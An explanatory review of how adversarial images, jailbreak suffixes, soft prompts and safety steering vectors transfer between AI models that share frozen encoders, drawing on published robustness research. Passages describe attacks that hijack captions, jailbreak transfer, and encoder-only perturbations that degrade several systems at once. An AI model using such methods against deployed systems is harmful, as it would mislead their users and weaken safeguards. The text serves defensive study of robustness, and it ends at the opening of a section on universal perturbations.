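# Shared frozen components and the transfer of attacks, steering vectors and safety fixes between AI models

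## What are shared frozen components, and what can pass through them?

Developers build most AI systems that handle both images and text by taking a language model and a network that turns images into lists of numbers, then training a small connecting piece between them. The two large parts usually exist already, often because another company or laboratory released them. The developer may leave their weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged, in which case the parts are called frozen. A shared frozen component is a pretrained part that several systems contain and that each developer keeps frozen while training the rest.

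Two systems that share a frozen component compute the same function at that point, even if the rest of each system differs. An altered image or learned vector developed against the component in one system may therefore also work in the other. This might help an attacker reach many products with one piece of work, or a defender distribute a repair.

### From image to answer

A vision-language model (VLM) answers in text when given images and text. It normally consists of a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors, a small trained network called the projector, which converts those into vectors a language model can read, and the language model itself. In symbols,

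F(x) = L(M(φ(x))),

where x is the image, φ the vision encoder, M the projector and L the language model. L also reads the user's question, which the formula leaves out.

*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity and gives the sizes at each step. The input image is 384 by 384 pixels. The encoder, a Google network called SigLIP, divides it into a grid of 27 by 27 patches and outputs a vector of 1,152 numbers for each patch, 729 vectors in all. The projector turns each of these into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the length that this language model uses for words. The tokenizer, a fixed procedure, splits the question into units called tokens, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The 729 image vectors go into slots reserved for them in the token sequence, and the language model processes the whole sequence. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL works in much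 the same way. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), its patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

The language model therefore receives information about the picture only through φ, not as pixels. If φ gives the same output for two pictures, the model will give the same answer to the same question about either one (random sampling aside), however different they look to a person.

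The encoder's abilities come from an earlier training run. CLIP, the best-known encoder of this type, learned from 400 million image-text pairs. It has an image half φ and a text half ψ (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Robust CLIP*), which were trained to give nearby vectors to a picture and a text with similar content. SigLIP and its successor SigLIP 2 were trained in a related way.

### From prompt to picture

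Image generators have a similar layout with text at the front. *ImageTTS* (2026) lists the steps for FLUX.2 klein, a generator from the company Black Forest Labs. A tokenizer splits the prompt t into tokens. A text encoder ψ, here a Qwen3 language model from Alibaba, turns them into vectors, and a matrix W brings these to a length of 3,072. The generator proper, G, is a transformer with 3.9 billion parameters. It starts from random noise z and refines it in steps, with text vectors and picture vectors in one joint attention operation. It works on a compressed version of the image, and another pretrained network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), has a decoder D that expands the result into pixels:

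image = D(G(Wψ(t), z)).

The text encoder, ψ, stays frozen throughout. Later components can't recover what it drops from the prompt, just as they can't recover what φ drops from the picture. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the report on an open image generator, compares the text encoder to a sensor that limits the information available to later components, and argues that more computation later can do little to make up for a weak encoder.

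### Why developers freeze parts

Developers freeze components largely to save memory and computation. Training a network requires memory for the intermediate results of every layer that will change, and freezing the vision encoder halved that memory for *VectraYX-Vision-1B*. A frozen encoder also gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so a developer can run it over the training data once, store the vectors and reuse them, as *Probing the Latent World* (2026) did with a video encoder.

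Training an encoder from scratch can also fail. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compared a frozen SigLIP 2 with several other designs, including the same architecture started from random weights and trained along with the language model, which tripled the run's computation. The researchers had decided in advance to continue only if, after 6 billion tokens, the model was extracting at least 0.10 nats (a unit of information) about text in images or about screen layouts. Both values stayed below 0.01, so they stopped. These were small models on short schedules, so training from scratch might still succeed at scale, but the result shows the extra computation and risk of failure that a developer on a modest budget can avoid by using a pretrained encoder.

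Developers also freeze components to keep their outputs stable. *Anticipate Before Acting* (2026), on models that navigate by following instructions, froze both SigLIP and the projector so that the visual vectors would not change while other parts of the model were learning to use them. *JUICE* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), which built a model that generates images and text together, kept its encoders frozen because they already held knowledge learned at scale and because fixed features could serve as both the model's input and its generation target. A fixed interface also lets a developer later swap in a hardened encoder, one retrained so that small input changes barely affect its output, without retraining the rest of the model.

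Systems also tend to improve when the components they borrow are better. *Boogu-Image-0.1* held a 1-billion-parameter generator fixed and changed only the frozen text encoder. The score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, rose from 0.603 with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.648 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The models were not fully trained, so only the trend is meaningful. It gives developers a reason to use the strongest encoder available, which tends to be the one other developers are using.

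### Which systems share which parts

The standard example is a pair of open VLMs from 2023, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5. They have different language models (MPT-7B and Vicuna-7B) but share a frozen vision encoder, the original CLIP ViT-L/14. Schlarmann and colleagues chose them for this reason, and many of the transfer experiments use these two models or related ones.

Some developers of newer VLMs freeze the encoders, while others keep training them. Google's Gemma 4 has a frozen vision encoder in every size but one and a frozen audio encoder in the two smallest (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). All sizes use the same 262,000-entry tokenizer as Google's closed Gemini models. Alibaba's developers started Qwen3-VL's encoder from the published SigLIP 2 weights and continued training it (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses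 the same contrast in the previous generation, with a "pure" SigLIP in Gemma 3 and a jointly trained encoder in InternVL3. Freezing can also be temporary. The *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a warm-up in which the developers train only the connecting piece before unfreezing the encoder.

SigLIP is popular because it scores well. SigLIP 2 variants took third, fourth and sixth place in the ranking of encoder and language model pairings in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

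The older design for image generators combines CLIP with T5-XXL, a text-only language model from Google. FLUX.1 uses both, and *NanoFLUX* (2026) reports about 120 million parameters for CLIP and 5 billion for T5-XXL. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses the same two plus a second, larger CLIP, and joins the outputs of all three into one sequence, according to *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026).

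Since 2025, developers have been replacing these with general-purpose language models and VLMs, very often Alibaba's. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL because its language and visual spaces are already aligned, it remains good at language, and it accepts images, which makes image editing possible (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen-Image's successor uses a frozen Qwen3-VL (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). *Z-Image* (2025) describes another Alibaba generator, which uses Qwen3-4B as its text encoder. FLUX.2 klein, from a different company, also uses Qwen3-4B. Boogu-Image and Mamoda2.5 both use Qwen3-VL-8B.

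A stronger encoder does not automatically improve the generator. In the controlled runs of *Mamoda2.5* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B scored lower than the older umT5 on GenEval (65.52 against 67.30) when the generator received the text through separate cross-attention layers. It scored higher only when text and image vectors shared one sequence.

Models also share VAEs. Z-Image uses the one from FLUX, according to *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026). Lumina-Image 2.0 uses the same VAE, and *oboro* (2025) lists Google's Gemma-2-2B as the model's text encoder.

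| System | Encoder | Treatment in training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | SigLIP, 400M parameters | frozen | *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B | 150M vision, 305M audio | frozen | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, 31B | 550M vision | frozen | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 12B | none | not applicable | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
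| InternVL3-14B | InternViT, 300M | trained jointly | *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2 | trained further | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | Qwen3 | frozen | *ImageTTS* |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen3-VL | frozen | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |

### Freezing is a choice

Some recent comparisons have favored trainable components over frozen ones. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that maps text, images, audio and video to vectors for search. The researchers ran the same training stage twice from a text-only starting point, once with a trainable vision encoder and once with a frozen one. On MMEB-v2, a benchmark of 78 image, video and document tasks, the trainable version scored 52.27 and the frozen version 48.18. The gap was widest on images (50.10 against 44.35) and narrowest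 on visual documents (62.26 against 60.59). Both runs used an intermediate recipe, and the result may not apply to models that generate text, for which the researchers call the earlier evidence mixed.

In robotics, *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compares two robot-control models built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B that differ only in whether the vision encoder was frozen. The frozen version scored 38 to 49 percent lower on the study's measure of how well a model's internal features line up with the robot's trajectories, depending on how far ahead the trajectories extended. This measure is a proxy for task success, so it is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores above.

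Developers can also drop the encoder. Gemma 4 12B replaces the 550-million-parameter vision encoder with a single matrix of 35 million parameters, applied to raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels, and takes in raw audio in a similar way. Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide* explains that separate encoders add delay and fragment memory. A model built this way has no separate vision encoder to share, but others can still reuse its tokenizer or build on it as a base model.

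### What can pass through

An optimized artifact is anything that somebody finds by optimization against a model and then reuses. Artifacts differ in where they enter the pipeline.

An altered image enters at the input, x. The attacker changes each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation budget, so the altered image x′ satisfies ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. With ε = 4/255, no colour value moves by more than 4 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which a person will hardly notice. In an example from Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA captions a photograph as a busy city street, but after a change within that budget it outputs an invitation to visit a web address.

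A text suffix is a string that, when added to a request, makes a model comply where it would have refused. It also enters at the front of the model, where the tokenizer processes it like any other text. A soft prompt skips the tokenizer. It consists of optimized vectors placed before the input, which don't have to correspond to any real tokens. For instance, a few dozen such vectors could make a model answer every question in legal prose.

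A steering vector is added to a model's internal activations and changes its behaviour without retraining. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, compute one from 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pair describing nearly the same scene in a safe and an unsafe version. They average the internal vectors for each prompt, subtract the unsafe prompt's average from the safe prompt's, and average these differences over all pairs to get v. They then replace each vector h in an image generator's text encoder with h + αv, where α sets the strength. This moves the picture away from violent or sexual content, so an artifact can be a safety measure as well as an attack.

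Data-space attacks change the input itself, for example by altering an image or adding a suffix. Harmful uses of soft prompts and steering vectors are representation-space attacks. Anyone can upload an image to somebody else's chatbot, but adding a vector to its activations requires control of the running model. A jailbreak is any input, whether text or image, that makes a safety-trained model give harmful answers it would normally refuse.

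An artifact is optimized against one model, the source. It transfers if it also works on another model, the target. For attacks, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that have the intended effect. Each study chooses its own definition of that effect, so the rate at which an attack makes a caption wrong can't be compared with the rate at which it makes a model produce the attacker's exact sentence.

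### Three degrees of sharing

In the simplest case, the source and target models contain an identical component, so φ_source(x) = φ_target(x) for every input x. This is true of OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5. EmbeddingGemma 2 and the smaller Gemma 4 models also share an audio encoder, which stayed frozen and which Schechter Vera and colleagues describe as "bit-identical".

The target may instead contain a fine-tuned descendant, which is a component that developers made by training the shared weights further. EmbeddingGemma 2's vision encoder started as the smaller Gemma 4 vision encoder and was then trained in two more stages, on about 2.6 trillion tokens in total. Qwen3-VL's encoder descends from SigLIP 2, and *Penguin-VL* (2026) traces another encoder, VL3-NaViT, to the SigLIP family. We can't tell from a shared origin alone how much the outputs of two encoders now differ.

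Separately trained parts with similar geometry are at the far end of the range. They share no weights but may arrange the same inputs in similar ways, so that a simple map T, such as a rotation, roughly turns one model's vectors into the other's: φ_target(x) ≈ Tφ_source(x). Geometric alignment is the degree to which two models' vectors for the same inputs point in the same directions after such a map is applied. Poppi and colleagues transfer a safety direction from Llama 3.1, a language model, to the T5-XXL encoder in FLUX.1. The two differ in architecture, training data and tokenizer, so the researchers have to fit T before the direction is meaningful in the encoder.

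A system can share an identical component with some systems and only a related one with others. Qwen-Image-2.0 contains a frozen Qwen3-VL, so it shares an identical component with any other system that uses the same Qwen3-VL model unchanged. But Qwen3-VL's vision encoder was trained further from SigLIP 2, so it is related but not identical to the encoder in systems that froze SigLIP 2 as released.

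## Why would something optimized on one model work on another?

Take two systems, A and B, that contain the same frozen vision encoder φ. Somebody adds a small perturbation δ to an image x. The encoder's output then moves by

Δ = φ(x + δ) − φ(x).

This formula doesn't include the projector or the language model, so Δ is the same in A and B. An attacker with a copy of the encoder can compute Δ without access to either system. The two systems differ only in what they do with the shifted vectors.

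### One shift, two projectors

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers and Δ = (3, 0). System A's projector leaves vectors unchanged, while system B's rotates them by 90 degrees. A's language model then receives a vector displaced by (3, 0), and B's receives one displaced by (0, 3). If the attacker only wants to spoil the answer, both systems are vulnerable, because each language model receives a vector 3 units away from the correct one.

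Now suppose the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and the direction (1, 0) leads to it in A's language model. The attack pushes A by 3 in that direction and B by 0. B moves along (0, 1) instead, which may lead to a different wrong answer or to no visible change. The attack can therefore still disrupt the output after this change of projector, but the attacker can no longer choose which wrong answer the model gives.

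A rotation is a favourable case for the attacker because it preserves length. A projector could instead shrink the first coordinate to a tenth, and the remaining displacement of 0.3 might not change the answer. So even general damage can fail to transfer between systems with an identical encoder.

An attacker can regain some control by choosing a target in the encoder's output space. If an altered cat photograph has the same φ output as a real dog photograph, every system built on φ will treat it as the dog photograph. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* about "student" image classifiers, whose developers copy a public "teacher" network, freeze its first K layers and train the rest for a new task. The researchers altered images so that the teacher's output at the last frozen layer came close to its output for a chosen target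 image, and tried 1,000 random pairs of images per task. The flower classifier had no frozen layers, so they could only work from the teacher's original weights.

| Student's task | Frozen layers | Classified as the target | Misclassified in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | none | 1.1% | 37.25% |

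The tasks also differ in their data, teacher network and how much the images changed, so the table can't isolate the effect of freezing. Results within a single task are better evidence. On traffic signs, success peaked when the researchers matched layer 10, the last frozen layer, and fell at deeper layers, which the student had retrained. On faces, success stayed above 88.4 percent from layer 13 on but dropped to 1.2 percent at layer 10 and below, because early layers respond to lines and edges that a small perturbation can't imitate well.

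Wang and colleagues also tried a conventional attack, computed through the teacher's output layer. Fewer than 0.3 percent of those images fooled the students, even though the face and iris students contained nearly all of the teacher's layers unchanged. The attack had optimized the images to cross the teacher's decision boundaries, which differed from the students'.

Matching a target picture gives a limited kind of control, since the attacker can obtain only what some target picture would already produce.

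### Two networks that compute the same function

Researchers had transferred altered images between classifiers and text jailbreaks between language models, but two groups failed to transfer jailbreak images between vision-language models (VLMs). In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed that transfer depends on whether an attack changes the model's input or its internal vectors, an idea they first worked out in a very simple setting.

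A network turns the input into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and reads off a score with a fixed weight vector w:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network stores the same information in different coordinates. With Q an invertible H-by-H matrix, its internal vector is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weight vector is Qᵀw. The changes cancel:

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x) = f(x).

This holds for every input, including altered ones, so f̃(x + δ) = f(x + δ). A data-space attack therefore does the same harm to both networks, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about Q.

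For a representation-space attack, the attacker adds a vector r to the internal vector. The first network's score changes by w · r. The second network's score becomes

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + r) = f(x) + w · (Qr),

so it changes by w · (Qr). For one particular r the two changes might happen to be equal. They are equal for every r only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which is a strict condition that an arbitrary Q will not normally meet. With w = (1, 0), r = (3, 0) and Q a turn of 90 degrees, the first network's score changes by 3 and the second's by 0, as in the example with two projectors.

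The same algebra applies to a safety direction, with "benefit" in place of "harm". Adding Q⁻¹r to the second network instead of r would restore the full effect, because (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹r) = w · r. The map T that Poppi and colleagues fit between a language model and an image generator's text encoder is an attempt to estimate such a Q⁻¹ from data.

Unlike these two networks, two VLMs that share a frozen encoder don't compute the same overall function. They have the same φ but different projectors and language models. Only Δ is certain to be the same in both, so altered inputs are not guaranteed to transfer perfectly between them.

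### How much survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation (possibly combined with a reflection) and calculated how much of the harm remains. The attacker may add a vector of length at most ε. The most harmful choice against the first network points along w, namely r = εw/‖w‖, and changes the score by ε‖w‖. The transfer ratio R is the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first:

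R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. At R = 1 the attack transfers fully, and at R = 0 it has no effect. A negative R means that it moves the second network's score in the direction opposite to the one the attacker wanted.

A random rotation sends w in a uniformly random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. Positive and negative values are equally likely, which makes the sign of the effect a coin toss and the mean of R zero. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/H, and this is the variance of R. The typical size of R and the chance of a large value follow:

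E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH)),

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, two open language models, have internal vectors of 4,096 numbers. For H = 4,096, the first formula gives E|R| ≈ √(2/12,868) ≈ 0.0125, so the attack keeps on average about one eightieth of its strength and is as likely to push the wrong way as the right way. For t = 0.1, the bound is 2 exp(−20.475), so the chance that at least a tenth of the effect survives, in either direction, is at most about 2.6 in a billion.

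How much of an attack survives a random rotation depends heavily on the dimension. In two dimensions, the mean of |R| is 0.64, so most of an attack would typically survive. At 1,152 dimensions, the length of the SigLIP patch vectors described earlier, the mean is about 0.024 and the bound for t = 0.1 is about 0.6 percent. The 90-degree turn in the earlier example was deliberately chosen to be bad for the attacker, but at 4,096 dimensions almost any random rotation is about as bad, because the new w is on average within one degree of perpendicular to the old one.

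### A test on ten classifiers

To see whether trained networks behave this way, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers all used the ResNet18 architecture and reached about 95 percent accuracy. They differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights.

The researchers took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to a different class of the researchers' choosing. They optimized it against one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on the rest. They added the perturbation either to the images (the data-space version) or to the internal vectors at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, letting the later layers run as usual (the representation-space version).

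Perturbations of the images worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the internal vectors worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others. Larger perturbations affected the attacked networks more but didn't transfer better, and attacking more networks at once didn't improve transfer either. Perturbations at layer 1 did transfer somewhat, which Gupta and colleagues suggest is because the networks' internal vectors have not yet diverged very far at that depth.

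This is a fairly clean comparison, since the architecture, the data and the attacker's aim stayed fixed. However, the perturbations were large, with bounds from 0.25 to 1.0, well above the 4/255 used in studies of barely visible changes. The experiment is therefore evidence about transfer but not about whether the attacks would go unnoticed. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that representation-space attacks also fail to transfer between classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

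### Where real networks depart from the model

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. For classifiers like theirs, a rotation seems to account for most of the difference. *Measured or Real?* (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks from three seeds on CIFAR-10 and compared their final features one coordinate at a time. Agreement was 0.005 at first. With the best rotation fitted on half of the test images, agreement on the other half was 0.902. An arbitrary rotation couldn't account for all of the difference, because these networks' features are never negative and a rotation usually makes some coordinates negative.

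Other differences can't be undone by rotation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional representations so that the researchers could plot them. Cars were next to trucks and cats next to dogs in all ten plots. Airplanes were next to birds in only five, and in four others frogs lay between them. Rotating or reflecting a plot doesn't change which classes are neighbours. Two dimensions leave little room for ten classes, so networks of normal width may well disagree less.

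Related models depart from the theory in the opposite direction, because their Q is far from random. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model with about 3 billion parameters on three datasets and compared the vectors of 13 versions without first fitting a map between them. The average cosine between two versions' vectors for the same text was above 0.9, where 1 means identical directions, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed language models. Accordingly, soft prompts carried over between the fine-tuned versions but mostly failed between the independent models. In the theory's terms, fine-tuning had left Q close to the identity matrix and R close to 1.

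Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity measure, compares the overall arrangement of two models' vectors, and rotating one model's vectors doesn't change the score. Some of the independent pairs had a CKA as high as 0.99 but a cosine below 0.05. A developer who looked only at CKA might expect a steering vector to work unchanged in a model where it would do almost nothing.

Altered inputs also transfer less reliably in practice than in theory, because two real models never compute exactly the same function. Angell, Brinkmann and He ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families (*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, 2025). To measure how similar two models were, they checked how often the models agreed on which of 10,000 harmless prompts were nearest to a given one. The more similar two models were,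 the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

They also made two models' representations more alike by training one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original, which makes it less likely that the correlation merely reflects some other property of the models. Their similarity measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so a rotation wouldn't affect it. That fits the theory, in which an attack on the input transfers whatever Q is, as long as the two functions agree.

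### Older explanations from image classifiers

Years before VLMs became common, researchers were studying why two separately trained classifiers would agree on altered images that neither had seen in training.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how close different models' decision boundaries (the surfaces where the predicted class changes) are to each other. For two simple networks that recognize handwritten digits, it found on average about 44 mutually perpendicular directions in which a small change fooled the source, the model the attack was designed on. About 25 of these also fooled the target, the other model. For two convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, only about 15 directions fooled the source, and about 2 of these also fooled the target. The boundaries were close together. In the direction of an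 attack, the source's boundary was 1.64 units from the image on average, and the boundary of a target trained to resist attacks was another 0.63 units away. The attacks moved images by 5 units, which is usually enough to cross both.

They also proved a condition under which transfer must occur. A network meets it if its features largely preserve the direction in pixel space from the average image of one class to the average image of the other, and its final weights point partly along that direction. Shifting images in this direction will then fool the network on some of them, so any two networks that meet the condition share this weakness. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, the shift reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2 to 39 percent and a fully connected network's from 99.3 to 43 percent. A convolutional network fell from 99.9 to 76 percent even though it did not meet the condition,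 which shows that the condition is not necessary for transfer.

Transfer can also fail between two accurate, vulnerable models. Tramèr and colleagues added two pixels to images of 3s and 7s, with matching signs for 7s and opposite signs for 3s. A quadratic model can use this clue, but a linear model can't. Before the pixels were added, attacks transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60 percent of the time. Afterwards, small perturbations still fooled each model, but those that fooled one did not fool the other, because the models now relied on different features.

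Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption about the images instead of the networks. They supposed that a smooth function g generates images from a list of many independent random numbers, so that a small change in the numbers causes only a small change in the image. Let L be the largest factor by which g can stretch a distance, and let two classifiers disagree on at most a share p of the images. If neither predicts any class too often (at most a share ½ − p of the time), then a perturbation of length at most η that fools both exists for at least

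1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2) − 2p

of the images. With η = 2L and p = 0.05 this comes to about 73 percent. When there are many random numbers and g is smooth, 2L is small compared with the typical size of an image. The cost of having to fool two classifiers at once is only the term 2p.

This theorem shows that a shared perturbation exists, but not that an attacker who optimizes against one classifier will find it. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, give an example with two linear classifiers that separate the same points. The most natural attack on each classifier, which moves a point straight towards its boundary, has no effect on the other. They also prove that some direction fools both, and show how to construct it from the training data.

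*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that attacks transfer because of how networks represent concepts. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap, and a small push along one also activates others. Models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why the same push works on several of them. In synthetic settings with controlled overlap, the attacks matched those the theory predicted. It is still unclear how much of the transfer between large models this explains.

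### From a shifted encoder to a changed answer

An attack on a whole VLM through its encoder has further to go than an attack on a classifier. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, consider an attacker who optimizes δ against a surrogate encoder and never queries the target system. With y as the correct answer to a question q about the picture, they count the attack as successful if

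L(M(φ_target(x + δ)), q) ≠ y.

For an attack to transfer, the perturbation must shift the output of the target's encoder, although the attacker may have computed it on a different encoder. Zhang and colleagues call this cross-encoder transferability. The shift must then pass through the projector and the language model and still change the answer, which they call encoder-to-model transferability.

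A perturbation automatically meets the cross-encoder condition if the target contains the encoder the attacker used, but it may well not if the encoder is different. Zhang and colleagues identified the 20 percent of image patches that mattered most to each model, then measured the overlap between models by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. The overlap between SigLIP and a large CLIP encoder was 0.156, only slightly above the 0.11 or so expected for two sets picked at random.

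Sharing an encoder does not guarantee that the encoder-to-model condition holds. The same measure gave 0.112 for LLaVA and the large CLIP encoder, which is chance level, even though LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder is a large CLIP model. So the patches that stand out in the encoder were not the ones the full system relied on when it generated text. These maps are an indirect guide, since changing a low-scoring patch could still alter the answer, but they suggest one way a large Δ could have little effect on what the system writes.

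The test y is also lenient, because any wrong answer counts. An attacker who needs a particular sentence, or compliance with a harmful request, also needs the shift to arrive in a particular direction. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* identifies this as the main obstacle to transferring jailbreak images. Text enters different VLMs through a common tokenizer, but each VLM's projector maps images to its own region of directions, a mismatch the paper describes as a natural defence. It mainly defends against control of the output, since a projector that changes Δ's direction without shrinking it still passes a corrupted representation of the image to the language model.

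## How far do altered images carry between systems with the same vision encoder?

An attacker who alters an image to shift a shared encoder's output may be able to make every system built on that encoder misread the image, even without controlling what each system writes.

An attacker can download a public encoder such as CLIP and, without access to the language model, give a harmless-looking picture nearly the same encoder output as a picture of something else. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) concluded that this makes attacks easier, particularly on closed commercial products that contain a public encoder. They tested the idea on two open models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, so their conclusion about closed products was an inference. They also wanted harmful answers rather than mere mistakes, and harmful answers have proved much harder to transfer from one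 model to another.

### OpenFlamingo and LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether mistakes carry over between systems. They used OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5, which share only CLIP, to caption photographs from COCO, a standard dataset with five human-written captions per photograph.

They scored the captions with CIDEr, which counts the words and short phrases a model's caption shares with the five human ones and gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the collection. Good models can score above 100. The researchers altered 500 photographs within a budget of ε = 4/255 to make one model's captions as bad as possible, then gave the altered photographs to the other model.

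| Images | OpenFlamingo's CIDEr | LLaVA's CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.7 | 115.5 |
| Altered against OpenFlamingo | 1.1 | 25.5 |
| Altered against LLaVA | 8.3 | 3.1 |

Images altered against OpenFlamingo did 80 percent as much damage to LLaVA as images altered against LLaVA itself. In the other direction, the figure was 91 percent. These figures are high given that the images were optimized through the whole source model, including its language model. They could have exploited peculiarities of parts that the target doesn't have, and then they would have failed on it.

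Transfer from OpenFlamingo to LLaVA may have been weaker because LLaVA reads the output of CLIP's second-to-last layer instead of its last. An attack on LLaVA damages that output, and the damage continues through the last layer to OpenFlamingo. An attack on OpenFlamingo, however, may rely partly on the last layer, which LLaVA never uses. This is only a guess. OpenFlamingo is also the weaker captioner of the two and may simply be easier to disrupt.

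The transferred images only had to cause a bad caption of any kind. Schlarmann and colleagues also made images that got LLaVA to output exact sentences they had chosen, and these worked in all 150 attempts with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. But they made and tested those images on LLaVA alone, so their transfer result doesn't show whether control over a model's exact output carries to other systems.

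They concluded that systems with the same non-robust encoder are vulnerable whatever their other parts, even if the systems are closed. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because both models contain CLIP and they didn't test a third model with an unrelated encoder. The images might have worked on almost any VLM of the time. The transfer did fail when the target contained a hardened version of CLIP, but that encoder resists altered images in general, so the failure doesn't show that transfer depends on a shared encoder.

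### Using the encoder alone

If Shayegani and colleagues are right, an attacker doesn't need a complete system. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VEAttack* for attacks that simply make a system misread an image. They altered images to move CLIP's output away from its output for the originals, without using any caption, question or language model. They then scored captions of COCO images with CIDEr, as Schlarmann and colleagues had.

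At ε = 4/255, OpenFlamingo's score fell from 79.7 to 3.7 and LLaVA's from 115.5 to 7.1. A larger LLaVA, with a 13-billion-parameter language model, fell from 119.2 to 6.5. Halving ε to 2/255 reduced the average loss only slightly, from 94.5 to 90.6 percent.

LLaVA's score is well below the 25.5 it got on images altered against OpenFlamingo. So images altered against the bare encoder seem to transfer better than images altered against another complete system that contains it, presumably because none of the alteration is aimed at parts that the target lacks.

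The altered images also worked across tasks. The attack on the encoder reduced LLaVA's caption score to 7.1. When Mei and colleagues instead attacked LLaVA end to end to spoil its answers to questions, its caption score on the resulting images was still 58.5. However, the encoder attack harmed question answering less than captioning. Accuracy fell by 75.7 percent on TextVQA, where the answers are in text within the picture, but by only 45.2 percent on VQAv2, which asks general questions about photographs. Mei and colleagues found that LLaVA's language model attends more to the words of the prompt when it answers a question than when it writes a caption. A model can also get some answers right without using the picture.

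Mei and colleagues address the possibility, raised earlier, that a projector might shrink Δ until nothing is left. Suppose that the projector is a single matrix W. Then

‖ΔW‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖Δ‖,

where σ_min(W), the smallest singular value of W, is the smallest factor by which W scales the length of any vector. They measured about 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5, which would mean that at least 60 percent of the shift survives whatever its direction. LLaVA turns vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096, so its projector has room to preserve every direction. But LLaVA-1.5's projector actually has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, and the bound doesn't strictly apply to that. Nor does a large shift at the language model's input prove that the answer will change. The fall in caption scores is much stronger evidence than the bound.

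An altered image's effect also depends on which of the encoder's outputs a system uses. CLIP produces one vector for each patch of the image and one that summarizes the whole image. LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Its score fell to 25.5 when Mei and colleagues attacked only the summary vector, and to 7.1 when they attacked the patch vectors. Two systems with the same encoder could therefore differ in how vulnerable they are to the same image if they use different outputs.

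### One perturbation for every image and every classifier

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each picture, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every picture. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a universal perturbation computed from a public encoder would disrupt whatever classifiers other people later built on that encoder.

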